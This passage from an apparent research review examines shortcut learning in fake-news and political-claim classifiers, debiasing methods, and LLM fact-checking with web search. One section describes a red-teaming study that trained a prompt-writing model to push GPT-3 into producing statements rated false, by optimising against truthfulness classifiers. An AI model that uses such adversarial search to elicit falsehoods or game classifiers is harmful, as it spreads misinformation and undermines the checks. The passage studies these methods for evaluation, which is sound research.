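Verma found that testing on later data hardly lowered scores on ISOT, with F1 at 0.977 for the linear model and 0.992 for DistilBERT. Such a test seems the natural way to imitate real use, but most of the corpus dates from 2016 and 2017, and publishers rarely change their style that quickly.

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) compared several kinds of change on 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, covering 2017 to 2022. They trained a classification layer on top of DeBERTa and left most of the encoder unchanged. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones, and is less sensitive to label frequencies than F1.

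| What is new in the test data | Score on familiar data | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The year, with the same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| A major event, the COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The pandemic brought many new words into the news but did not lower the score. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about earlier events. The score fell most when the training data contained no right-leaning publishers. Performance on neighbouring years was similar, and the low average for unseen years partly reflects 2017, whose articles come from a somewhat different mix of publishers.

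This is what one would expect from a model that recognises publishers' habits. Training on these labels encourages a model to learn those habits, because each article has its publisher's label regardless of its own accuracy. The researchers removed publishers' names and other obvious clues, but style remained. The study is therefore better evidence about which changes disrupt a classifier than about whether the classifier can judge truth.

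The effect of a change in publishers can also be mistaken for an effect of time. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on articles from 2019, and its macro F1 fell from 0.787 on that year's articles to 0.613 on those from 2020. But the number of publishers in the source collection also rose from 261 to 519, and the share of reliable articles fell from 78 to 48 percent, so the passing of a year may have had little to do with the drop. Some shortcuts do stop working over time, though. In the earlier experiment by Murayama and colleagues on fact-checked claims, politicians' names helped BERT within one period and harmed it in the next.

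A model's knowledge also goes out of date. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested large language models on fact-checked claims without web search. The mean squared error rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.8 on claims from after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Errors also rose on text-only claims, so the growing number of videos among the later claims does not explain the increase. The models lacked facts that nobody could have known when their training data were collected.

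*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found largely stable performance across the years on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. But models without extra information had such low accuracy that it could not have fallen much. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was right about 26 percent of the time.

When a dataset is split by date, a model that relies on a lasting shortcut can score better than one that relies on outdated knowledge. Changing the source is a harder test for the shortcut and doesn't require the model to know about later events.

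### What happens when someone optimises against the classifier?

All these tests use texts that somebody wrote for other reasons. A classifier faces a more demanding change when a person or program searches for texts that get a particular answer from it. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, did this while looking for prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements:

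1. They collected 20,000 statements from GPT-3. Contractors labelled each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither.
2. They trained five classifiers based on RoBERTa on these labels.
3. They trained another language model to write prompts for GPT-3, rewarding it when the classifiers rated GPT-3's continuation as false. The reward also encouraged varied prompts.

The share of GPT-3's texts that the classifiers rated false rose from 30 to 74 percent. The prompts had drifted to American politics and often mentioned Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. The training data contained hardly any political statements. None of the training statements labelled false mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Democrats.

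Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had generalised to a new topic and that the political texts were frequently false. Some may have been, but many of the printed examples are garbled fragments with no clear claim, which would be better labelled "neither". On ordinary validation data, the classifiers correctly labelled only 44 percent of the false statements. The high ratings could therefore also mean that the search had found a topic on which the classifiers wrongly label text "false".

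In a comparison experiment with a clearer result, the researchers repeated the search with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. These classifiers had correctly labelled 78 percent of the true validation claims and 75 percent of the false ones. After the search, they rated 95 percent of GPT-3's texts as false, but the texts showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were toxic descriptions of violent events and were neither true nor false.

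## Can training methods remove shortcuts?

Training methods can weaken a known shortcut, but nobody seems to have shown that they make a classifier of political claims better at judging truth. The clearest gains, about ten points or more, come from FEVER, whose false claims contain unusually obvious give-away phrases. On later news, the gains are mostly one or two points. None of the main studies tested its method on LIAR.

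The training methods meant to remove shortcuts discount what a deliberately biased model already predicts, treat names separately from the rest of the text, or change the data.

### Give-away phrases in FEVER

Each FEVER claim comes with Wikipedia sentences that support it, refute it or do not settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 33.3 percent. NSMN, the leading system in a public competition on FEVER, also read the evidence and scored only about eight points higher than BERT.

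To find out why, they ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information, the measure that Murayama and colleagues later applied to MultiFC. Most of the top phrases for refuted claims were negations:

| Phrase | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

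These phrases appear because FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that.

Some of BERT's accuracy could still reflect knowledge from pretraining, so Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on the claims alone. InferSent reached 57.3 percent with pretrained GloVe vectors and 54.1 percent with random vectors, which contain no outside knowledge. Patterns in FEVER's own claims must therefore account for most of the margin over the baseline.

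### A test set on which the claim alone is useless

Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test set. For each of 239 original pairs of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but the opposite facts. Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gave two more pairs, for a total of 956. Here is one example:

| | Evidence that calls Tim Roth English | Evidence that calls him American |
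|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor." | supported | refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor." | refuted | supported |

Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so a model that uses only the claim or only the evidence cannot exceed 50 percent accuracy. World knowledge doesn't help, because the model has to follow the evidence even when the evidence is false, as in the Tim Roth example.

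BERT with evidence scored 86.2 percent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims but only 58.3 percent on the new pairs. NSMN fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent. Two people who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels on 94 percent of them, so the new sentences were not especially odd.

### Reweighting the training claims

To reduce the bias, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that break the pattern, such as supported claims that contain "did not". Each claim *i* gets an extra weight *α*ᵢ, which is never negative. The bias of phrase *w* towards label *c* is then the weighted share of claims containing *w* that have this label:

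*b*(*w*, *c*) = Σ (1 + *α*ᵢ) over claims with *w* and label *c* / Σ (1 + *α*ᵢ) over all claims with *w*.

For each phrase, the procedure takes the largest share held by any one label. It chooses the claim weights *α*ᵢ that minimize the sum of these shares plus a penalty for large weights. During training, it multiplies the loss on each claim by 1 + *α*ᵢ.

The weights lowered the share of claims containing "did not" that are refuted from 83 to 35 percent, close to the one-third expected if the three labels were evenly split. If 83 of 100 claims with the phrase are refuted and keep a weight of 1, the other 17 need an average weight of about 9 to bring the share down to 35 percent.

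BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. ESIM, an older neural network, gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on the ordinary claims. With about 700 new pairs, each score on them has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points. Both gains are smaller than that, so they are credible mainly because the two models improved by about the same amount.

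The weights removed nearly all of the association between the top phrases and the label, but the gain was small, and BERT still scored 23 points lower on the new pairs than on ordinary claims. Either the model used other cues, or removing these cues was not enough to make it learn to compare the claim with the evidence.

### Discounting what a biased model already knows

Reweighting requires a list of phrases. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, instead trained a second model to find the cues. On FEVER, this biased model sees only the claim, while the main model sees both the claim and the evidence. Their most successful method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If the biased model gives label *y* the probability *b*(*y*) and the main model gives it *m*(*y*), the combined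 probability is

*p*(*y*) = *b*(*y*)*m*(*y*) / Σₖ *b*(*k*)*m*(*k*).

The main model learns from the error of this combined prediction, which is 1 − *p*(correct label). Suppose that there are two labels and the main model is undecided, so that *m* is 0.5 for both:

| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Error signal | Error signal without the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
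| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the biased model already classifies a claim correctly, the main model gains little by learning the same cue. It learns most from claims where the cue is misleading. After training, the researchers use only the main model.

A second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss by (1 − *b*(correct label))². For the three rows above, the factors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81.

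Both methods, like reweighting, require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) tries to avoid this by using TinyBERT, a much smaller model, as the biased model. It sees the same input as the main model but is too weak to learn much beyond the easy patterns. These are the results for BERT on FEVER, where each study trained its own ordinary version for comparison:

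| Study | Method | Ordinary FEVER claims | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | ordinary training | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| | reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | ordinary training | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| | debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% |
| | product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% |
| *Learning from others' mistakes* | ordinary training | 85.6% | 55.1% |
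| | product of experts with a weak model | 82.0% | 60.0% |

Product of experts gained almost ten points, apparently without losing accuracy on ordinary claims. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46 percent accuracy on those claims, but *Learning from others' mistakes* lists 84.46 percent for the same method, so there may have been a small loss. The weak-model version gained about half as much and clearly did worse on ordinary claims. Even the best score, 66 percent, is roughly 20 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary claims.

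*Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) describes counterfactual inference, which uses a biased model to estimate the effect of a shortcut and then subtracts it. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose possible shortcuts as yes-or-no rules about the text, then checks whether the classifier depends on them before trying to remove them. This could help with cues that nobody has thought of, but only those the language model can put into words.

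#### Why LIAR is a harder case

On FEVER, the main model can still learn how the claim relates to the evidence when the method discounts the claim-only prediction. A LIAR classifier usually receives only the claim as input. An equally strong biased model with the same input could learn everything the main model could, including any useful facts, and the method would discount all of it.

A narrower biased model, such as a bag-of-words SVM or a model that is given only names, would make more sense. But word counts can also capture weak legitimate cues, such as the word "everybody" in a sweeping claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that erase every feature a biased model could use, because some of these features may be necessary for the task.

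LIAR's cues are also harder to list than FEVER's. A short list of negations covers much of FEVER's problem, whereas LIAR's associations seem to be spread over many names, topics and talking points. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa on claims alone and got 61.5 percent on FEVER's three labels but only 28.7 percent on the six labels of LIAR-PLUS. They attribute FEVER's bias to shortcuts annotators took when writing claims, and LIAR's to the political viewpoints in real statements.

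### Training a separate model on names

Since names are among the most plausible shortcuts in political claims, several researchers have tried to remove their influence. Zhu and colleagues developed a method called ENDEF for this purpose, using posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Between 2010 and 2017, 97 percent of the posts in their data that mentioned Donald Trump were real, but in 2018 only 33 percent were. A model that had learned to trust posts about Trump would therefore do badly in 2018. (The earlier figure comes from only 29 posts. Hong Kong is a sturdier example, with 212 earlier posts, of which 73 percent were fake, compared with 27 percent in 2018.)

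Zhu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. A name can affect the predicted label directly, because posts about that person were mostly real or mostly fake in the training data. It can also affect the label through the content of the post, which depends on who the post is about. ENDEF tries to remove the direct effect and keep the indirect one:

1. A small network sees only the names in the post and produces a score *r*(names).
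2. An ordinary detector, such as BERT, sees the whole text and produces a score *r*(text).
3. During training, the predicted probability that the post is fake is *σ*(0.8 × *r*(text) + 0.2 × *r*(names)), where *σ* turns a score into a probability. A further loss term trains the names network to predict the label by itself.
4. For new posts, the method drops the names network and uses *σ*(*r*(text)).

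With two labels, adding scores in this way is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so ENDEF is closely related to product of experts. If the names already predict the label, the detector gets a weaker error signal. The detector can still learn about names, since they are still in its input.

The researchers trained five detectors on Weibo posts up to 2017 and tested them on 3,711 posts from 2018. They did the same with GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news. Adding ENDEF raised BERT's macro F1, averaged over ten runs, from 76.0 to 77.1 percent on Weibo and from 78.7 to 79.7 percent on GossipCop. Gains across all detectors and both datasets ranged from 0.1 to 2.6 points. ENDEF also deletes or masks random words and names during training, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from this and how much from the names network.

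Another test used ten months of posts from a working detection system in 2021, with 774 fake posts and 30,977 real ones. ENDEF raised BERT's macro F1 by a relative 0.6 percent, but the company's rules did not allow the researchers to publish the original score. A version of ENDEF then went into daily use, so the method seems practical even though its benefit is small.

A classifier may still rely on shortcuts after the effect of names is removed. Zhu and colleagues count writing style and emotion among the signals that generalise better. That may be true for Weibo posts from one year to the next, but on ISOT, models that relied on a news agency's style failed when the publishers changed.

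ENDEF's published tests do not include LIAR. Testing it on LIAR would require claims from a later period than the training data, and LIAR has no dates. Researchers could instead train on LIAR and test on the later claims in LIAR-New.

### What masking names destroys

A simpler approach is to delete or replace names before training. Murayama and colleagues found that this slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiFC claims from the same period and raised it on later ones. They also tested the MultiFC model on Constraint, a set of social media posts about COVID-19 from 2020. With the full text, it labelled 53.0 percent of the posts correctly, hardly better than the majority baseline of 52 percent. Accuracy rose to 66.4 percent when they deleted all names, and to 68.9 percent when they replaced only people's names with the office or occupation listed in Wikidata.

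Replacing people's names with their offices significantly improved accuracy in 6 of the 12 combinations of training and test data. On celebrity news, it lowered the MultiFC model's accuracy from 66 to 59 percent, although that test had only 100 articles.

Replacing a name with an office may also preserve a shortcut and let it carry over to another dataset. In MultiFC, Obama's name is associated with false claims, and in Constraint, 98 percent of the occurrences of "donald trump" were in false posts. If both names become "President of the United States", a model that learned from MultiFC to label claims about Obama false can apply the same pattern to posts about Trump. This cannot explain most of the gain on Constraint, because deleting all names worked nearly as well, but it could explain the few points by which replacement did better.

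Masking also removes information that a fact-checker would need. One false post in Constraint claims that 18 states, including the US, the UK and Australia, asked India's Prime Minister Modi to lead a task force against the coronavirus. With the names deleted, the post reads "18 states including and request PM to head a task force", followed by the purpose. Nobody could check this version, so masking has turned a Possible claim into an Impossible one, in LIAR-New's terms. Replacing names can introduce errors too. Wikidata supplied "Chief Minister of Gujarat" for Modi, an office he had left six years before the pandemic.

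Losing the names matters less when the model also receives evidence. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, replaced each name with its type and an identifier that shows whether the claim and the evidence mention the same person or place. A model can still detect that the claim puts person 1 in place 1 while the evidence puts the same person in place 2. A model trained on news headlines and articles was over 10 percent more accurate on FEVER with masked names than with the original text. The identifiers would not help a claim-only model, which has no evidence to compare with the claim.

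Masking is also safer for tasks that do not depend on truth, since judging whether a statement is true often requires knowing who made it. Dayanik and Pado (2020) studied models that find statements by political actors about what they intend to do. Recognising that a sentence states an intention rarely requires knowing the speaker. The models recognised statements by frequently mentioned politicians more reliably, but masking names and pronouns during training reduced this difference without hurting overall performance.

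*Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) reports the largest gain from replacing names. It used SHAP to find suspicious cues, then removed web addresses and emoticons and replaced names. Performance on outside data rose by an average of 65.78 percent, with no significant loss on the original test data. This increase is relative, so it may be less impressive than it sounds. For example, a rise in score from 0.35 to 0.58 is an increase of about 66 percent.

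### Adding data that break the pattern

Instead of adjusting the training procedure, researchers can add examples on which the shortcut fails. Thorne and Vlachos took models already trained on FEVER and trained them further on about 700 symmetric pairs, less than 1 percent of FEVER's size. They tested the models on a separate set of such pairs:

| RoBERTa's training | Ordinary FEVER claims | Symmetric test |
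|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER mixed with the pairs | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then the pairs | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| FEVER, then the pairs, with a penalty | 85.1% | 89.6% |

Further training had the largest effect but lowered RoBERTa's performance on the original task. One reason is that the pairs have only two of FEVER's three labels. The penalty in the last row, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. It adds (*λ*/2) × *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)² to the loss for every parameter *i*, where *θ*ᵢ* is the old value, *θ*ᵢ the new one, and *F*ᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to that parameter. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

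These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because ordinary BERT reaches 74.8 percent on this version of the symmetric test but 58.3 percent in the original study. The test pairs also have the same structure as the added pairs, so the gains may overstate how well the models handle evidence in general. Still, a few hundred well-chosen examples had more effect than any of the adjusted losses had on their test set.

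Less carefully designed data can also help. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on small collections of news articles, then added NELA-GT-2019, a large collection in which articles are labelled by the reliability of their publisher. Average macro F1 rose by 27.0 points on collections other than the one the model was first trained on, while performance on the original collection fell by 0.7. With hundreds of thousands of added articles from many more publishers, the habits of a single outlet no longer predict the label. But training on publisher-level labels directly rewards recognising unreliable publishers, so BERT may have learned a shortcut that works for more outlets.

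### Reversing a cue at test time

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of whether debiasing works, compares seven detectors on 16 datasets. LIAR is not among them, and the dataset called Politifact consists of articles that average almost 1,100 words. The paper's test, TruthOverTricks, pairs a cue with one label in the training data and with the opposite label in the test data. For example, all fake texts might be negative in tone and all real ones positive in the training data, with the reverse in the test data.

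Wan and colleagues first looked for cues already present in the datasets. They used automatic classifiers to sort the texts by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral) and topic, and also sorted them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a language model. They then selected training and test texts so that the association between a cue and the truthfulness labels was reversed in the test set. When sentiment was the cue, DeBERTa's accuracy on Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours, fell from 89.7 to 31.0 percent.

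However, the selection left few texts for testing. The test sets ranged from 2 to 92 texts, and the Pheme figure comes from 29. On a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, reversing the style cue raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, but that test set had only two texts. Individual results from this part of the study are therefore unreliable, though most of the large changes were declines.

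The second part avoids this problem by having a language model rewrite the texts to add a cue, such as a positive or negative tone, while keeping the content. All texts in the ordinary test sets then remain usable, up to 200 per dataset and about 2,500 in total. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Detector | Ordinary data | Sentiment reversed | Formality reversed | Word choice reversed | Author's age reversed |
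|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 74.6 |
| CMTR (debiasing) | 76.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 73.6 |
| DISC (debiasing) | 78.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 73.7 |
| CATCH (debiasing) | 78.2 | 17.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 73.1 |
| Mistral, untrained | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3, untrained | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 53.8 |

BERT's accuracy of 9 percent is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than 50 percent would be. The labels were about evenly split in most datasets, so a model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. To be wrong far more often than that, BERT needed a reliable signal. It had learned which label went with which sentiment and kept applying that rule after the association changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on outside sentiment datasets also rose by up to 26.7 percent, although nobody had trained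 it on sentiment labels.

The performance of the three debiasing methods fell almost as much as BERT's. CMTR summarises texts before classifying them, while DISC and CATCH are designed to separate causal features from incidental ones. None of them was given the information that sentiment was the cue. In the training data, sentiment and truth predicted the labels equally well, so the methods could not identify which one was incidental.

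The test is also harsher than ordinary data because it gives detectors a cue that predicts the label perfectly. It shows that they will use such a cue when one is available, not that they rely on sentiment to reach their usual 78 percent. The researchers kept BERT and DeBERTa fixed and trained only a small network on their output, so fully fine-tuned encoders might behave somewhat differently. The author's age had almost no effect, but this doesn't show that the detectors are robust, because human judges could not recognise the intended age in the rewritten texts.

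Wan and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Llama 3 were robust because language models capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that neither model was trained on the manipulated texts, so neither could learn the false association. Random guessing would be just as robust, and these two small models were only 4 to 9 points more accurate than random guessing on the ordinary data.

### Rewriting texts before classification

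To counter the injected cues, Wan and colleagues developed SMF, a shortcut mitigation framework in which a language model rewrites every text before both training and testing. It either paraphrases the text, summarises its factual content or makes its tone neutral. If all texts end up sounding alike, the classifier can no longer rely on the cue. These are BERT's average accuracies, in percent:

| Cue | Without SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral tone |
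|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversed | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Formality reversed | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Word choice reversed | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Author's age reversed | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 838 percent, is DISC's rise from 6.8 to 63.9 percent. For sentiment, even the best version leaves BERT at 40 percent, so some of the cue must survive the rewriting. When there was hardly any cue to remove, as with the author's age, rewriting lowered accuracy by about two points. Two rewrites in a row can work better than one. On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, neutralising the tone and then summarising raised DeBERTa's accuracy with reversed sentiment to 69.2 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for neutralising alone.

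Rewriting LIAR statements could change the rating they deserve as well as their style, because they are so short that one strong word can decide the rating. If a language model softened "never below zero" to "rarely below zero" in Trump's claim about GDP, the claim would become much more accurate but keep its Pants on Fire label. Human judges found that the cue-adding rewrites usually preserved the facts, but they only judged whether two texts described the same fact, which is a looser test than PolitiFact's.

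### Removing a cue does not add a fact

Except for partial solutions such as the weak biased model, all of these methods need someone to name the shortcut or supply data in which it fails. Even a perfect method would only stop a model from using a cue. It would not give the model the facts it needs to check a claim, such as how often American output has shrunk since 1947.

Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that detectors do poorly when few cues are available. They turned questions and answers from two existing datasets into short statements, such as one about when someone was last on the moon, and made false versions by substituting a plausible wrong answer. True and false statements therefore have nearly the same style and differ mainly in one fact. The detectors did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

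Successful debiasing could therefore lower a claim-only model's score on LIAR, and a researcher who looked only at LIAR's test set would conclude that the method had failed.

LIAR-New would allow a more informative test, because RoBERTa scored higher on the Impossible claims than on the Possible ones. A method that removed shortcuts should lower the macro F1 on the Impossible claims towards 50 percent. It would raise the score on the Possible claims only if RoBERTa already encoded relevant facts that, because of the shortcuts, had not affected its predictions.

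## Do large language models with web search avoid the problem?

Large language models with web search only partly avoid the problem. Prompting a model instead of training it on LIAR prevents it from learning which words go with which label in LIAR's training set. But its pretraining data may include PolitiFact's verdicts, or it may find them online. In a test that excluded pages published after each claim, the best models of early 2026 rated about 90 percent of new claims correctly with web search. Accuracy was much lower in other tests, and the labels are a poor standard for judging models that explain their answers.

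### What prompting changes

Buchholz (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, tested fine-tuning and prompting on LIAR's six ratings. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the training statements labelled 29.5 percent of the test statements correctly. GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned on LIAR, received each statement with PolitiFact's definitions of the ratings and a request for evidence. It labelled 26.6 percent correctly, about the same as BERT. The gap between the two GPT models is only 37 statements, and they differ in more than their training on LIAR.

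One of GPT-3.5's answers bears on whether PolitiFact's verdicts had leaked into its training data. PolitiFact rated mostly true a statement that Bernie Sanders had voted against the Brady Bill, a gun-control law. GPT-3.5 called the statement false and cited a 2016 PolitiFact article as evidence that Sanders had voted for the bill. Buchholz presents this as a model and a fact-checker drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. But the two disagree about how Sanders voted, so the model more likely garbled or invented the citation. It had evidently absorbed something about PolitiFact, but not this verdict.

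### GPT-4 with the fact-check in front of it

In 2023, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* reported an oracle test, in which researchers give the model ideal evidence instead of having it search. GPT-4 received each LIAR-New claim and PolitiFact's article about it, with or without the final verdict.

| What GPT-4 received | Version of GPT-4 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only, asked for a score | March 2023 | 60.5 |
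| Claim only, asked for true or false | March 2023 | 68.8 |
| Claim and article without the verdict | March 2023 | 78.7 |
| Claim and article without the verdict | June 2023 | 90.6 |
| Claim and article without the verdict | August 2023 | 90.7 |
| Claim and full article | August 2023 | 98.6 |

Part of the rise from 60–69 to 90.7 comes from a change in model version. With the March version alone, the article added 10 points to the better claim-only score and 18 to the other. The gain is still large, but it has the same limits as results on LIAR-PLUS because GPT-4 received a finished argument whose writer already knew the rating.

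*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* describes a similar test with a search step. The researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on the six ratings, while standard models without them scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that access to the right information limits these models, rather than how they reason over it.

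The experiment cannot support the second half of that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The matching summary was among the top three for 96 percent of claims, so a model mostly needed only to recognise the claim and copy the rating. Such a system would be useful when a politician repeats an old claim, but it would have no verdict to copy for a new one.

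### When the model has to search for itself

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, tested a more realistic system on 588 claims from LIAR-New. A main model reads the claim and writes search queries. A second model summarises the search results without seeing the claim, and the main model can search again before it answers. In one experiment, the researchers blocked PolitiFact's website to imitate a claim that PolitiFact has not yet checked. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent:

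| Search | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Ten results per query, PolitiFact allowed | 60.3 | 70.3 |
| Ten results per query, PolitiFact blocked | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Two results per query, PolitiFact blocked | 56.5 | 63.7 |

This version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, which could have included every verdict in LIAR-New. GPT-3.5's training data ended before the first of these claims was made. Without search, the two models scored the same, which suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised many verdicts or could not recall them when prompted.

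Search improved GPT-4's score by 11 points, or by 8 points when the researchers blocked PolitiFact. The size of the remaining gain is uncertain because the 95 percent margins of error on the three GPT-4 scores range from 6.5 to 8.5 points. Blocking PolitiFact also leaves other pages that repeat its verdicts accessible, as in MultiFC.

Tian and colleagues found that search made no difference on the claims that were easiest to check, those with the Possibility label "Possible". Among claims with missing context, search helped most when the missing piece was a text that the claim referred to. It made some models perform worse when the claim left out the place or the speaker. The researchers suspect that these models found information about the wrong place, whereas a model without search would treat the claim as being about the United States, which is usually right for PolitiFact.

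Models with search often find the published verdict unless the fact-checker's site is blocked. In the study of curated context, search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50 on about 6,100 PolitiFact claims. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of all its answers, or 72 percent of those with any link. Two Gemini models gave almost no links and did worse with search than without it. GPT-4o's improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well it would check a claim that PolitiFact had not yet checked.

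### Why did search lower the score on LIAR?

Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without search on 24 datasets of claims. Search raised the F1 score on 14 of them and lowered it on 10, including LIAR:

| Dataset | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| LIAR-New | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| PubHealthTab | 49.3% | 30.8% |

One likely reason for the drop on LIAR is that its claims are old and undated. PolitiFact rated the claim that inflation had "gone up every month of the Biden presidency" mostly true in April 2022, but GPT-4 found data from January 2024 and classified the claim as false. Thibault and colleagues attribute this example to LIAR, but it must come from LIAR-New, since LIAR ends in 2016. The problem should be worse for LIAR, whose claims were up to 17 years old when the researchers ran the search. A model that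 looks up growth in "the last quarter" to check Trump's 2015 claim about GDP will probably find the wrong quarter.

The labels may also have contributed. Thibault and colleagues' description of the dataset seems to count LIAR's "barely-true" claims as true. If they scored GPT-4 the same way, they would have marked it wrong when a search led it to correctly judge such a claim misleading. They may not have done so, because their results on LIAR-New resemble those of Tian and colleagues, who split the scale in the usual place.

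Web search can improve accuracy on LIAR. In *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025), a system built on a language model reached 61.5 percent accuracy without search and 65.7 percent with it. GPT-4o alone reached 60.6 percent. The paper gives BERT's accuracy as 53.5 percent and describes the task as having six labels, but that is about twice BERT's six-label accuracy elsewhere. If the task was in fact binary, BERT did worse than a program that always answers "true" on the standard test set. Either way, the paper's comparison between BERT and GPT-4o is unreliable.

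To test whether dates are the problem, researchers could add the date to each claim and exclude pages published after that date. Excluding those pages would also remove the fact-check.

### Newer models on newer claims

*VeriTaS* applies such a date limit. Its latest test has 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. Models rate each claim on a scale from −1 to 1, and the table shows how often the rating falls in the correct third of the scale:

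| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Half of the claims are acceptable as presented, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. Claude's low accuracy without search partly reflects cautious scoring. It had the smallest mean squared error of all the models, so it must often have given scores near zero where others gave strong scores in the wrong direction. Search also reduced the errors of the four newer models on claims without images or videos.

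This is the best available evidence that a model can check claims whose verdicts it has neither memorised nor looked up. But *VeriTaS* covers fact-checkers from many countries, and they seldom write about accurate claims, so the researchers had language models use the published fact-checks to rewrite false claims into correct ones. The rewritten claims might differ in style from the originals, which would create a new shortcut. The researchers found that models had no noticeable advantage on the rewritten claims, but acknowledge that a model trained or prompted to exploit the difference might still do so.

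A claim published after the cutoff can also be answerable from memory. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025 and tested six models in three steps:

1. The model wrote a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracted the pieces of evidence from this article and from the professional one.
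3. Three measures of similarity compared the two sets. If all three exceeded a threshold, the researchers counted the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

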